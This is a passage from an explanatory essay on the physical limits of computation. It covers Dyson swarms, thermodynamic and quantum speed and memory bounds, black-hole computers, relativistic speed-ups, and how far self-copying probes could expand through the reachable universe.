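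Forethought thinks orbital data centres are unlikely to provide much of the world's computing before 2030 but could provide most of the new capacity during the 2030s. This seems plausible if Starship works as hoped, and far too optimistic if it doesn't. Either way, the Stefan-Boltzmann law determines the size of the radiators that people must pay to launch, but it doesn't prevent a megawatt or a gigawatt of computing in orbit.

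### The power of a whole star

Launching everything from Earth would become impractical well before an agent had used all the available sunlight. Suppose an agent wanted 1.2 quadrillion watts of computing in orbit, enough to warm the planet by about 2 degrees if the heat were released on the ground. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the hardware would weigh 48 billion tonnes. A thousand Starship launches a day would take nearly 900 years to lift it, so the agent would have to mine and manufacture in space.

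In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilization might eventually surround its star and use all of its light. Astronomers could look for the waste heat, since the structure would have to radiate as much energy as it absorbed. People now call it a Dyson sphere, although a rigid shell would be unstable and most versions are swarms of satellites on separate orbits.

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about three billion times the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Forethought's earlier note on the limits of AI progress allowed 5 orders of magnitude for energy captured on Earth and adds about 9 more for capturing all of the Sun's energy, which roughly matches that ratio. If the swarm did nothing but compute, the gain would be about 11 orders of magnitude, because Forethought's figure for the Earth is based on AI chips using only about 1 percent of the sunlight.

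At the Landauer limit for 300 kelvin, 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the Sun's output allows

3.8 × 10²⁶ / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second.

With the logic gates of 2023, the same power would allow only about 6 × 10⁴¹ operations per second. Robert Bradbury, who wrote an influential early description of computers on this scale, made a similar estimate. According to Gurses, Bradbury calculated 10⁴² operations per second from 10²⁶ watts and 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. If the Sun keeps shining at its present rate for another 5 billion years, its total output over that time could power about 2 × 10⁶⁴ erasures at the Landauer limit.

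Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres*, derives a slightly higher rate from the entropy of light:

r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T☉)

Here L is the Sun's output, T the temperature of the radiators and T☉ that of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 kelvin. The factor of 4/3 arises because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing into a sink at a fixed temperature. The last factor subtracts the entropy that arrives with the sunlight, which also has to leave. At 300 kelvin the formula gives about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second. Reversible computers could perform more operations than this, up to the limit set by their errors.

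### Colder radiators and larger swarms

A swarm with colder radiators can erase more bits with each joule, but cold surfaces radiate very little, so the swarm has to be much larger to lose the same heat. The sky limits this too. The radiation that fills space has a temperature of 2.725 kelvin, and a radiator absorbs it while emitting its own. A sphere of radius R therefore loses only

P = 4πR²σ(T⁴ − 2.725⁴)

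The table below applies this formula to the Sun's whole output. It uses the basic Landauer limit without Wright's extra factors. An astronomical unit (au) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

| Radiator temperature | Radius | Area compared with 300 K | Erasures per second | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 au | 0.008 | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 2.6 minutes |
| 300 K | 1.7 au | 1 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 29 minutes |
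| 100 K | 15 au | 81 | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 4.3 hours |
| 30 K | 170 au | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 2 days |
| 10 K | 1,500 au | 810,000 | 4 × 10⁴⁸ | 18 days |
| 3 K | 30,000 au | 310 million | 1.3 × 10⁴⁹ | 1 year |

Lowering the temperature from 300 to 3 kelvin allows 100 times as many erasures but requires 310 million times the radiator area. At 2.725 kelvin, the radiators would absorb as much heat as they emitted, so no area would be large enough. Even just above that temperature, the swarm could perform only about 10 percent more erasures than at 3 kelvin.

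Most of these sizes make little sense for an agent with limited matter. Wright calculates that once a swarm captures nearly all of the light, its rate of computation grows with the fourth root of its mass, so doubling the mass raises the rate by only 19 percent. An agent whose goal can always use more computing would gain far more by using the material around another star than by building a colder swarm around the first.

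A small swarm should be close to the Sun. At half the distance, each square metre of solar panel receives four times as much light, which outweighs the loss of efficiency from hotter radiators. By Wright's formulas, the best distance for a single satellite is less than one solar radius above the Sun's surface, where any known material would melt. In practice, the distance would depend on how much heat the chips can tolerate. A complete sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, radiating only outwards, would have a temperature of about 390 kelvin, somewhat hotter than the radiators in Turyshev's design.

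### Bradbury's nested shells

Bradbury proposed nesting several shells, each using the waste heat of the one inside it. He called the result a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian dolls. Wright shows that nesting gives no advantage to computers running at the Landauer limit.

Suppose the inner shell is at temperature T₁ and the outer one at T₂. Leaving out the constants they share, their rates are

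inner: (1/T₁)(1 − T₁/T☉) = 1/T₁ − 1/T☉

outer: (1/T₂)(1 − T₂/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T₁

When we add the two, 1/T₁ cancels and leaves 1/T₂ − 1/T☉, so an outer shell alone would have the same rate. For shells at 1,000 and 300 kelvin, the inner one would perform about a quarter of the erasures and the outer one the rest. If the engines that supply the power are less than ideally efficient, adding an inner shell lowers the total.

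The result depends on the computers operating at the Landauer limit, which today's chips exceed by a factor of 230,000. Such chips use the same energy per operation whether their surroundings are at 1,000 kelvin or 300. The inner shell can run its chips on sunlight, and all the energy leaves as heat at 1,000 kelvin. An ideal engine in the outer shell can turn 70 percent of this heat back into electricity to run more chips. If the star's surface is at 6,000 kelvin, the two shells together could use 1.53 times the star's output, because they use some of the energy twice. A single shell at 300 kelvin could use 0.95 times the star's output.

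The extra shell would have less than 1 percent of the outer shell's area, so Bradbury's idea is better for inefficient computers than Wright's main conclusion suggests. The difficulty is making chips that work at 1,000 kelvin. Each additional shell adds less. Wright finds that five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin, could use 3.56 times the star's output, and an infinite number over the same range could use about 5.4 times. The coldest of the five would be about 1,500 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

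### Material and building time

Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick around the Sun at the Earth's distance would take roughly the mass of the Earth. A swarm of thin panels would take less. The integrated panels that fit 16 megawatts into 150 tonnes have a mass of 3.15 kilograms per square metre. Covering a sphere at the Earth's distance with them would take about 9 × 10²³ kilograms, which is 15 percent of the Earth's mass or 2.7 times Mercury's.

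Satellites on random orbits would often shade one another, so they would need more area than the sphere to catch the same light. If their total area equaled that of the sphere, they would catch 63 percent of the light. Three times that area would catch 95 percent and take nearly half the mass of the Earth. Dyson described methods for taking planets apart to obtain this much material. He called the methods "crude and clumsy" and meant only to show that physics allows planets to be taken apart.

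Energy would not be the main obstacle. Lifting a kilogram free of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules. One square metre of the integrated panels produces about 340 watts, so it could generate the energy needed to lift its own material in about a week, or about a day on Mercury, where gravity is weaker. Mining, refining and manufacturing would take more energy, and nobody has built machines that can do all of this in space without supplies from Earth.

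The building time therefore depends mostly on how quickly such machines could make more of themselves. According to Wright, humanity has put very roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit, which block about 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's light. A complete swarm would take 63 more doublings. That would take about 126 years if the area doubled every two years, or just over five years if it doubled every month. At 17 percent a year, the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use, it would take about 280 years. The last doubling would have to process as much material as all the earlier ones combined, so assuming a steady rate to the end is optimistic.

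### Signals across the swarm

Light takes 29 minutes to cross a swarm with radiators at 300 kelvin. In that time, a 3-gigahertz chip completes about 5 trillion cycles. If each step of a calculation needed results from the far side, the swarm could complete only about 50 steps a day, despite its 10⁴⁷ erasures per second. With radiators at 3 kelvin, it would complete one step a year.

The delay hardly matters for work that divides into separate parts. Minsky's machine could give each satellite its own set of possible proofs to check and wait half an hour for news of a success. Calculations that need constant communication would have to stay within a small part of the swarm. One light-second is slightly less than the distance to the Moon, and the satellites within that distance of a given one make up about one three-millionth of the 300-kelvin swarm. At the Landauer limit, they could perform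 about 4 × 10⁴⁰ erasures per second, about 500 trillion times as many operations as today's gates could perform with the power of all the data centres on Earth.

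## A one-kilogram computer and a black hole: the limits on speed and memory

Power and waste heat limited the swarm around the Sun. An agent with only one kilogram of matter would also face physical limits, even if it could build anything physics allows. In 2000, Lloyd calculated the maximum speed and memory of a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop".

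### How energy limits speed

A computer has to change state to do anything, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for the change. Two states are distinct if a measurement can always tell them apart, as it can with a 0 and a 1. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, takes at least h/(4E) to move from one state to a distinct one, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

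The proof starts from the fact that a quantum state combines parts with different energies. Each part has a phase that turns like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to its energy. The state becomes distinct from its starting state when the hands, each weighted by its part's share of the state, add up to zero. If half the weight is at zero energy and half is at 2E, one hand stays still and the other points the opposite way after h/(4E) seconds.

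Margolus and Levitin showed that no other combination is faster by using the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for any angle x of zero or more. When the hands cancel, the average cosine and the average sine are both zero, and the average angle is 2πEt/h. Substituting these values gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t must be at least h/4E.

A kilogram has an energy of mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all of it went into computing, the Margolus-Levitin bound would allow

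4E/h = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

This figure applies to a system switching back and forth between two states. A system that passes through a long series of distinct states can make only half as many changes per second. Adding processors without adding energy doesn't raise the total, because a thousand logic gates sharing the same energy each run a thousand times more slowly. *Counting distinct states in physical dynamics* (Margolus, 2021) compares energy to the bandwidth of a radio signal. Doubling the range of frequencies in a signal doubles the number of separate values it can carry per second, and doubling a system's energy doubles the number of distinct states it can pass through per second.

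Lloyd's figure is about 4,000 times the number of erasures per second that the Sun's whole output could power at 300 kelvin. But the two numbers aren't directly comparable because, as Gurses points out, Lloyd's bound is on the reversible steps of a given mass. A joule spent at the Landauer limit can power about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures in total, while a joule that stays inside the machine allows 6 × 10³³ reversible steps every second for as long as the machine runs.

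The mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962. It is usually given as mc²/h, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's number. The number has held up better than Bremermann's argument for it, which started from the energy needed to send a bit. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty relation between time and energy. That relation limits how soon a system can reach a distinct state, which is how Lloyd uses it. It does not mean, as many people thought, that a precise measurement of energy needs a long time.

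### How much a litre can remember

Ordinary matter is a poor choice for memory because most of its energy stays locked in the mass of its particles. Lloyd therefore converts the whole kilogram into radiation and asks for its greatest possible entropy, which sets the number of bits. For energy E in volume V, the entropy is

S = (4/3) k (π²rV / 30ħ³c³)^¼ E^¾

where ħ is h/2π and r counts the kinds of particle present. With light alone, r is 2, and the litre holds 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Lloyd didn't need a complete list of particles to get this estimate, because even 10,000 times as many kinds would raise it only tenfold.

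The radiation would have a temperature of 590 million kelvin, nearly 40 times that of the Sun's core. Lloyd compares it to "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". The machine would have to hold the energy of a 21-megatonne bomb in one litre while controlling every particle. Releasing that energy would also be hard, since even fusing hydrogen into helium converts less than 1 percent of the mass to energy.

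Errors are a worse problem. The machine has to get rid of the entropy they produce, and a litre-sized cube at this temperature can radiate only about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second, so at full speed no more than about one operation in 10¹⁰ could go wrong. Even then, the cube would radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would use up the energy of its whole kilogram in a fifth of a nanosecond. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) mentions that reversible machines in general could store their errors instead, but this machine's errors would fill its memory in about as little time. Lloyd accepts that a real machine would have to run more slowly.

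Physicists briefly release energy on this scale when they smash heavy nuclei together. Lloyd estimates that one such collision at the Brookhaven laboratory performs about 10,000 operations on about 10,000 bits in 10⁻²⁵ seconds. Physicists have little ability to program the collision beyond choosing the initial state of the nuclei.

His more modest proposal keeps the kilogram as ordinary matter and stores one bit on each of its roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. Electromagnetic forces could flip each bit about 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Quantum computers already store bits on single atoms and nuclei, so the memory is imaginable. The speed would require almost perfect reversibility, because at room temperature a machine running on one kilowatt could erase a bit only once in every 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. Getting data in and out would also be slow. At 10¹² bits per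 second, reading 1 percent of the memory would take 3,000 years.

### The Bekenstein bound

Lloyd's memory figure is an estimate for one kind of contents. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit for any contents. A region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits.

Bekenstein derived his limit by imagining an object falling into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from view, and the hole's entropy, which is proportional to its surface area, grows. If the object could carry more entropy than the hole gained, dropping it in would break the second law of thermodynamics.

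For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the Bekenstein bound is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, about 75 billion times what Lloyd's radiation can hold. Only black holes are known to reach the bound. The bound rises with energy, so an agent might try to get more memory by packing more matter into the same litre. At about seven times the mass of the Earth, the litre would become a black hole that could hold 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits, and any further matter would make the hole larger than a litre.

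*Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) considers possible ways around this bound. One is to use a universe with a vast number of particle types, so that each particle's type stores extra information. Another is to store a number in the exact strength of a field, much as one scratch on a metre stick could encode a whole library if someone could measure its position precisely enough. Changing the field a lot within a small region takes so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. Other changes to the field would alter the particles the computer depends on. The bound also requires a limit on the precision of the measurement, for which Borsten and Kim give only a rough argument. Much of the case rests on the "swampland" conjectures, unproved proposals about what any theory of quantum gravity must forbid.

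### Squeezing the kilogram into a black hole

In the one-litre machine, each bit can flip about 10¹⁰ times before a signal crosses the machine, so step-by-step calculations would face the same delays as in the swarm around the Sun. A smaller machine reduces the delay, and the smallest possible machine is a black hole. A one-kilogram black hole has a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, more than 500 billion times smaller than a proton's.

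| | Ordinary matter, one litre | Radiation, one litre | Black hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10⁴⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Bits | 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Flips per bit per second | 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10³⁴ |
| Flips per bit while a signal crosses | 300,000 | 10¹⁰ | 0.2 |

Compression leaves the total speed unchanged because the energy is the same, but it reduces the memory to about 5 petabytes, which would fit on a few hundred large hard disks. It also lets every bit communicate with every other bit in less time than a bit takes to flip once.

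The hole then evaporates by giving off Hawking radiation, and smaller holes evaporate faster. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram hole would last 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, less time than light takes to cross an atom, and perform about 10³² operations. The simpler formula that Reilly and Lloyd use assumes that fewer kinds of particle escape and gives 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds. Both figures are uncertain because nobody knows which particles exist at the hole's temperature of 10²³ kelvin.

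An agent that cares about its total number of operations would gain little from using a one-kilogram black hole, whose only real advantage is that it finishes sooner. If the agent could turn the same kilogram entirely into electricity, the logic gates of 2023 would perform 1.4 × 10³² operations with it, about as many as Lloyd's black hole. At the Landauer limit, that electricity would be enough for 3 × 10³⁷ erasures.

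The total number of operations a black hole can perform grows with the fourth power of its mass. By Reilly and Lloyd's formula, a hole of about 70,000 tonnes would last a year and could perform 10⁶⁶ operations. It would also radiate, on average, more power than the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The entropy from all of a hole's errors has to fit in its memory, which grows only with the square of the mass, so heavier holes can tolerate fewer errors per operation. The one-kilogram hole could tolerate roughly one error in 10¹⁵ operations, and the 70,000-tonne hole one in 10³¹. Reilly and Lloyd conclude that error correction looks physically intractable even for very small black holes.

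### Getting the answer out

Nobody knows how to read the result of a computation out of a black hole. In outline, an agent would program the hole by choosing the exact state of the matter that forms it, then look for the answer in the Hawking radiation. This can work only if the radiation carries the information out. Lloyd wrote in 2000 that work in string theory suggested it does. In 2025, he and Reilly still treated this as an assumption.

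If it is true, the agent has to wait. Radiation from the first half of the hole's life looks completely random. Only after that can measurements on all the radiation so far reveal anything about what the hole computed, and the agent would need a full account of the hole's internal dynamics to know which measurements to make. For a hole with the mass of the Sun, the wait would be about 10⁶⁷ years. (Holes that large are more interesting as cold heat sinks.)

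Decoding a black hole's output might be hopeless even with all of its radiation collected. Daniel Harlow and Patrick Hayden argued in 2013 that the time needed probably grows exponentially with the hole's entropy, because the hole scrambles its contents much as a cipher scrambles a message. Their argument depends on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard for quantum computers. But Reilly and Lloyd, who have good reason to be hopeful about black-hole computers, also find it hard to imagine how anyone could program a hole or decode its output, even in principle.

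### Jordan's objection: fast computers with little energy

Lloyd assumes that each operation takes the computer to a distinct state. Jordan (2017) shows in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that a quantum computer's operations don't have to do this.

Jordan's design builds on one by the physicist Richard Feynman. It has a row of clock qubits alongside the qubits that do the calculation. The clock qubits are all 0 except for a single 1, which moves along the row like a particle on a track, and each hop applies the next gate. In quantum mechanics, the 1 need not have a definite position. Jordan spreads it over a stretch of the row as long as the calculation, which has G gates. He adds idle steps at both ends, so that no gate has acted at the start and nearly all of the 1 has passed the last gate by the end.

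The Margolus-Levitin bound limits how soon a computer can reach a fully distinct state, but the computer can apply many gates in that time. Similarly, a train a thousand sleepers long passes a thousand sleepers before it is clear of its starting position. Jordan's computer applies G gates while passing through only about three distinct states, however large G is. The gates run in a definite order, though the timing of each is very uncertain. In his worked example, the probability that the computer has finished all the gates is at least 88 percent.

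The number of gates per second for each joule grows in proportion to G, without limit. This proof concerns an idealized machine, but it refutes the claim that energy alone limits computing speed. In the basic version, longer calculations run more slowly, but the ratio still rises because the energy falls faster than the speed. To get ever more speed from a fixed amount of energy, Jordan has to make the forces between qubits stronger as G grows. He leaves open whether this can be avoided and whether such a computer could be made to tolerate noise.

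Sinitsyn (2017) comes closest to a reply in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*. He doubts that the design allows energy-efficient error correction and thinks that comparing it with a complete algorithm may be unfair. But he agrees with Jordan's main point and gives a simpler, though artificial, example. A single qubit turns by a thousandth of a half-turn for each 1 in a string of 0s and 1s. One measurement at the end rules out either 0 or 1,000 as the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 2,000. An ordinary counter would need 11 bits and would have to flip at least one of them fully for each 1. The qubit needs only a thousandth of the energy per step to run at the same speed.

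The same assumption may fail for black holes. *Complexity, action, and black holes* (2015) conjectured that black holes are the fastest computers in nature and that Lloyd's formula limits how quickly their states can grow more complex. *On the Time Dependence of Holographic Complexity* (2017) later calculated growth rates above that limit. Cottrell and Montero (2017), in *Complexity Is Simple!*, offer a likely reason. If a large black hole works like a circuit that applies one gate at a time, each gate changes the state too little to make it distinct from the previous one, so Lloyd's assumption fails. All of this work uses mathematical models, and nobody has tested it on a black hole.

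Lloyd's limit still applies to machines that reach a distinct state at every step, including ordinary digital computers, which may fall well short of it. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (Woods, 2024) finds that, for a computation of fixed duration, the gate rate of a machine with classical controls grows only with the square root of the power. Quadrupling the power then doubles the speed, whereas quantum controls could in theory nearly quadruple it.

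For other quantum computers, a speed limit has to come from further facts about the world. Jordan suggests the speed of light and the density of qubits, since a gate can't act on two qubits faster than a signal can travel between them. Light takes about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to travel between neighbouring atoms in a solid. With one qubit on each of 10²⁵ atoms, that allows around 10⁴³ operations per second, less than Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of pure energy. Denser qubits would raise the number, but Jordan isn't sure the argument still works at densities where quantum gravity matters. He thinks unlimited speed is unlikely to be possible in our universe.

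### Endless computation in a finite time

Relativity seems to offer a way around any limit on computing speed. Clocks that take different paths between the same two events can record different times, so an agent could leave a computer running, go on a fast journey and return to find that the computer has been working for much longer than the journey took by the agent's own clock. The agent has to be the one that travels because the traveller ages less.

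If an agent feels a steady acceleration equal to Earth's gravity throughout a round trip that takes 20 years by its own clock, the computer it leaves behind has about 29,000 years to run, according to Borsten and Kim's formula. The agent has to set out at very nearly the speed of light, and launching each kilogram at that speed takes as much energy as humanity uses in about two years. The trip shortens the agent's wait but doesn't increase the number of operations the computer performs.

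Accelerating harder gives a larger speed-up, but an accelerating observer also finds empty space warm. This is the Unruh effect, and the temperature is proportional to the acceleration. If an agent can survive temperatures up to T, then during a time τ on its own clock it can speed up the computer by a factor α of at most

α = e^(πkTτ/ħ).

At 300 kelvin, the required acceleration is about 10²² times Earth's gravity and the exponent grows by about 10¹⁴ every second, so no real traveller would get anywhere near this limit. The limit is of interest because it is finite. In a universe with a positive cosmological constant, the speed-up eventually stops growing. With the horizon about 17 billion light-years away, an agent accelerating at Earth's gravity could never achieve a speed-up of more than a factor of about 18 billion.

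Some solutions of Einstein's equations seem to allow an infinite factor. In a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, a computer can run forever by its own clock, while an observer can receive any signal it sends within a finite time by the observer's own clock. This would allow hypercomputation, or solving problems that no ordinary computer can. The best known is the halting problem, determining whether any given program will ever stop. Minsky's machine could have used such a spacetime to settle the Riemann hypothesis without a proof, by running a program that stops and sends a signal only if it finds a counterexample. If no signal arrived within the finite time, the hypothesis would be true.

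One such spacetime is anti-de Sitter space, which has a negative cosmological constant. The computer accelerates towards the edge of space, which it never reaches by its own clock, but the observer sees the whole journey in a finite time. The computer is exposed to faint Unruh radiation as it accelerates. Particles energetic enough to destroy it are extremely rare at low temperatures, but over an infinite time one is certain to arrive. Borsten and Kim estimate that the computer's life expectancy grows exponentially with the energy it can withstand, which makes the speed-up enormous but finite. Our universe appears to have a positive cosmological constant, so this scheme isn't available here.

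A rotating black hole looks more practical. The computer stays outside while the observer falls in, and just before crossing a second, inner horizon, the observer would receive signals from the computer's entire infinite future. But real black holes evaporate, which cuts that future short. The agent might keep the hole from shrinking by surrounding it with radiation at the same temperature, but the computer would then sit in that radiation, and a particle would eventually destroy it. Borsten and Kim also consider black holes with some kind of charge that prevents them from evaporating, and rely on the swampland conjectures to rule those out.

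The observer does no better, because mathematical results on the inner horizon suggest that small disturbances grow violently there, and a proposed principle of quantum gravity implies that anything trying to cross it burns up. A single fall can still beat Borsten and Kim's limit, since a fast enough observer gets from one horizon to the other in almost no time by its own clock. Their limit holds only as an average over a long life, and this observer's life would be short. Anything it learned would stay inside the hole, so an agent outside would gain nothing.

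A traveller could also gain a speed-up in a universe whose space closes up on itself, by circling it at nearly the speed of light and returning to the computer. This requires no acceleration, so there is no Unruh radiation. But empty space in a closed universe has a small energy due to the Casimir effect. To a fast enough traveller, this becomes a destructive stream of energy and momentum, so the speed-up is again finite.

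Borsten and Kim's limits assume that the observer always has a body, which excludes a kind of observer that could matter a great deal for AI. If a mind consists purely of information, someone could transmit it as light, bounce it off a distant mirror and load it back into a machine, and no time would have passed for it. Quantum teleportation could do the same for a mind that depends on quantum states. A software agent wouldn't need the mirror, because it could save its state, shut down and have the computer restart it when the answer was ready. The agent could make its own wait as short as it liked, but the computer would still need the same energy, memory and time to find the answer.

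## Expansion to other galaxies: how much matter can be reached

Suppose an agent starts with the 55 gigawatts that data centres use today and doubles its power supply every year. After 53 years it would have the Sun's whole output. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the light of all the stars in the Milky Way at 4 × 10³⁷ watts, so the agent would need about 37 more doublings to use the entire galaxy. But the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. In those 37 years, nothing the agent sends out can travel further than 37 light-years, a distance that takes in fewer than a thousand stars.

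From then on, growth depends on how fast the agent can take over new territory. If its frontier moves at the speed of light through evenly spread stars, its holdings increase with the cube of the radius, so at a radius of r light-years they grow by a fraction of about 3/r each year. That is about 17 percent at 19 light-years, the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use, and 2 percent at 150 light-years. The Milky Way's disc is only about 1,000 light-years thick, so a sphere much wider than that has few new stars above or below it, and the growth rate drops to about 2/r. At 10,000 light-years it is 0.02 percent a year. More efficient computers could make up for the slowdown for a while, until they reached their own limits.

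### Probes that copy themselves

A self-copying probe, or von Neumann probe, builds more probes from the material it finds, so the sender has to build only the first generation. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) cites estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for filling the galaxy this way. Each launch needs little energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives 4.5 × 10¹³ joules for a probe at 1 percent of light speed, which is correct for a mass of 10 kilograms. One square kilometre at the Earth's distance from the Sun receives that much sunlight in about nine hours.

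In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) extend the idea to other galaxies. They aim to show how easily one civilization could spread, which bears on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is at all common. The self-copying part of their probe weighs 30 grams. They base this figure on an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and builds a large structure that makes more acorns, and add mass for an AI and some manipulator arms. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design.

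The energy comes from a swarm of solar collectors made from Mercury. The builders start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. They need five years to turn each load of mined material into new collectors, which power more mining. Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the mass leaves in the last four.

Electromagnetic launchers then fire the probes, which carry only the fuel they need to stop. The table shows how long the swarm would have to run to launch probes to every reachable galaxy.

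| | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed | 50% of light speed | 80% | 99% |
| Launch mass with a 30-gram payload | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kilograms |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Swarm time, 30-gram payload | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Swarm time, 500-tonne payload | 940 years | 11,400 years | 4,400 years |

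The probes fly straight to their targets instead of hopping from star to star. On arrival, each builds a new swarm and launches slower probes at every star in its galaxy, so two or three stages are enough to reach everything.

### The undemonstrated steps

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task they can perform. Those are big assumptions, and the plan needs several things that nobody has built:

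- a machine that can make all its own parts from raw rock
- an AI that can run this process without help, in a place nobody has seen up close
- automated mining on the scale of a planet, including its hot core
- a launcher that can bring tonnes of material to half the speed of light
- a fission rocket that turns about 90 percent of the energy in its uranium into thrust, or a working fusion or antimatter rocket
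- hardware that still works after coasting for billions of years.

The antimatter estimate also assumes that making the fuel takes about as much energy as the fuel later releases, whereas all existing methods take far more.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of the design. A rocket has to slow down its unused fuel as well as its payload, so the mass it needs grows exponentially with its speed. This is why a 30-gram payload needs a 35-tonne fission probe. By their formula, halving the engine's efficiency would raise the probe's mass to about 9,500 tonnes. The swarm could still launch all the probes in about six days, so the plan can tolerate a large error in the assumed efficiency.

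Dust is harder to deal with. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive also grows exponentially with dust density. The longest trips need about 31 probes per galaxy, which the paper rounds up to 40. With ten times as much dust, they would need about 700 trillion.

These figures also assume that the probe can fold up so that only one square centimetre faces forwards. A 35-tonne probe that thin would be 18 kilometres long even if it were solid uranium. With a square metre facing forwards, it would suffer hundreds of dangerous hits on the longest trips at half the speed of light. Large probes would therefore need shielding or a way to repair themselves, and the paper mentions both without working them out.

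*Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots* (Gould, 2022) proposes another way to launch a craft, using the gravity of black holes that orbit much larger ones to fling it out of the galaxy at a tenth of light speed. At that speed, a craft could reach about 500 galaxies like the Milky Way within a billion years. Gould claims only to have shown that the energy for such a launch is available.

Another objection is that probes would copy themselves imperfectly. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that builders with limited time and resources would always accept slightly inaccurate copying. The errors would build up until the probes broke down, leaving each civilization with a small sphere of probes around it. *SETI in 2022* (2024), a review of research on alien intelligence, describes the reply that a mutant probe able to copy itself well would replace the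 others, and growth would continue.

That reply explains how the growth could continue, but not how it would still serve the agent that started it, because successful mutants needn't share that agent's goal. A better defence is that machines can check each copy against a stored master plan. These checks would have to be reliable, because although only two or three launches separate the first probe from the last, a 30-gram machine has to double its mass about 82 times to build a swarm with half the mass of Mercury.

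### Why accelerating expansion leaves a finite region

Even perfect probes couldn't reach everything. On a graph with time going up and comoving distance (distance measured on a scale that stretches with space) along the bottom, each galaxy is a vertical line. If space didn't expand, a flash of light from Earth would follow a straight slanting line that eventually crossed every galaxy's line. But because space stretches while the light is travelling, the light passes fewer galaxies in each billion years than in the one before. Its path gets steeper and approaches a vertical line that it never crosses, so neither light nor a probe from Earth can ever reach anything beyond that line.

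If dark energy stays constant, distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. If space were already expanding at that rate, light leaving now would cover about 8.7 billion light-years on the comoving scale in the first 12 billion years, then half the previous distance in each 12 billion years after that. These distances add up to 17.3 billion light-years. Ord calculates the actual total as 16.5 billion, because space is currently expanding at a slightly higher percentage rate than it eventually will.

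This sphere, the reachable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies. That is less than 5 percent of those in the observable universe, because we can see many galaxies that nothing we send can ever reach. Its total mass, counting energy as mass, is around 10⁵³ kilograms. About 69 percent of that is dark energy, and 98 percent of the rest is dark matter or thinly spread gas, which no one knows how to use. That leaves roughly 6 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms, the mass of 3 × 10²⁰ Suns. The stars in the reachable universe emit about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, which is 10²⁰ times the Sun's output. Power that started at 55 gigawatts and doubled every year would exceed that in 120 years.

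Slower craft can reach much less matter. An agent that can maintain a tenth of light speed reaches a tenth of the distance that light can, and a thousandth of the matter. Maintaining speed is hard because the expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes start at half the speed of light but travel only about 4 billion light-years, half the distance they would cover at constant speed. Refueling at galaxies along the way would let them reach roughly eight times as many galaxies.

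### Whether an agent should hurry

About three galaxies pass out of reach every year, which is only one part in 5 billion of the reachable total. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years loses 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years loses 2 percent, and a billion years loses 20 percent. After about 150 billion years, the agent could reach only the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with the Milky Way.

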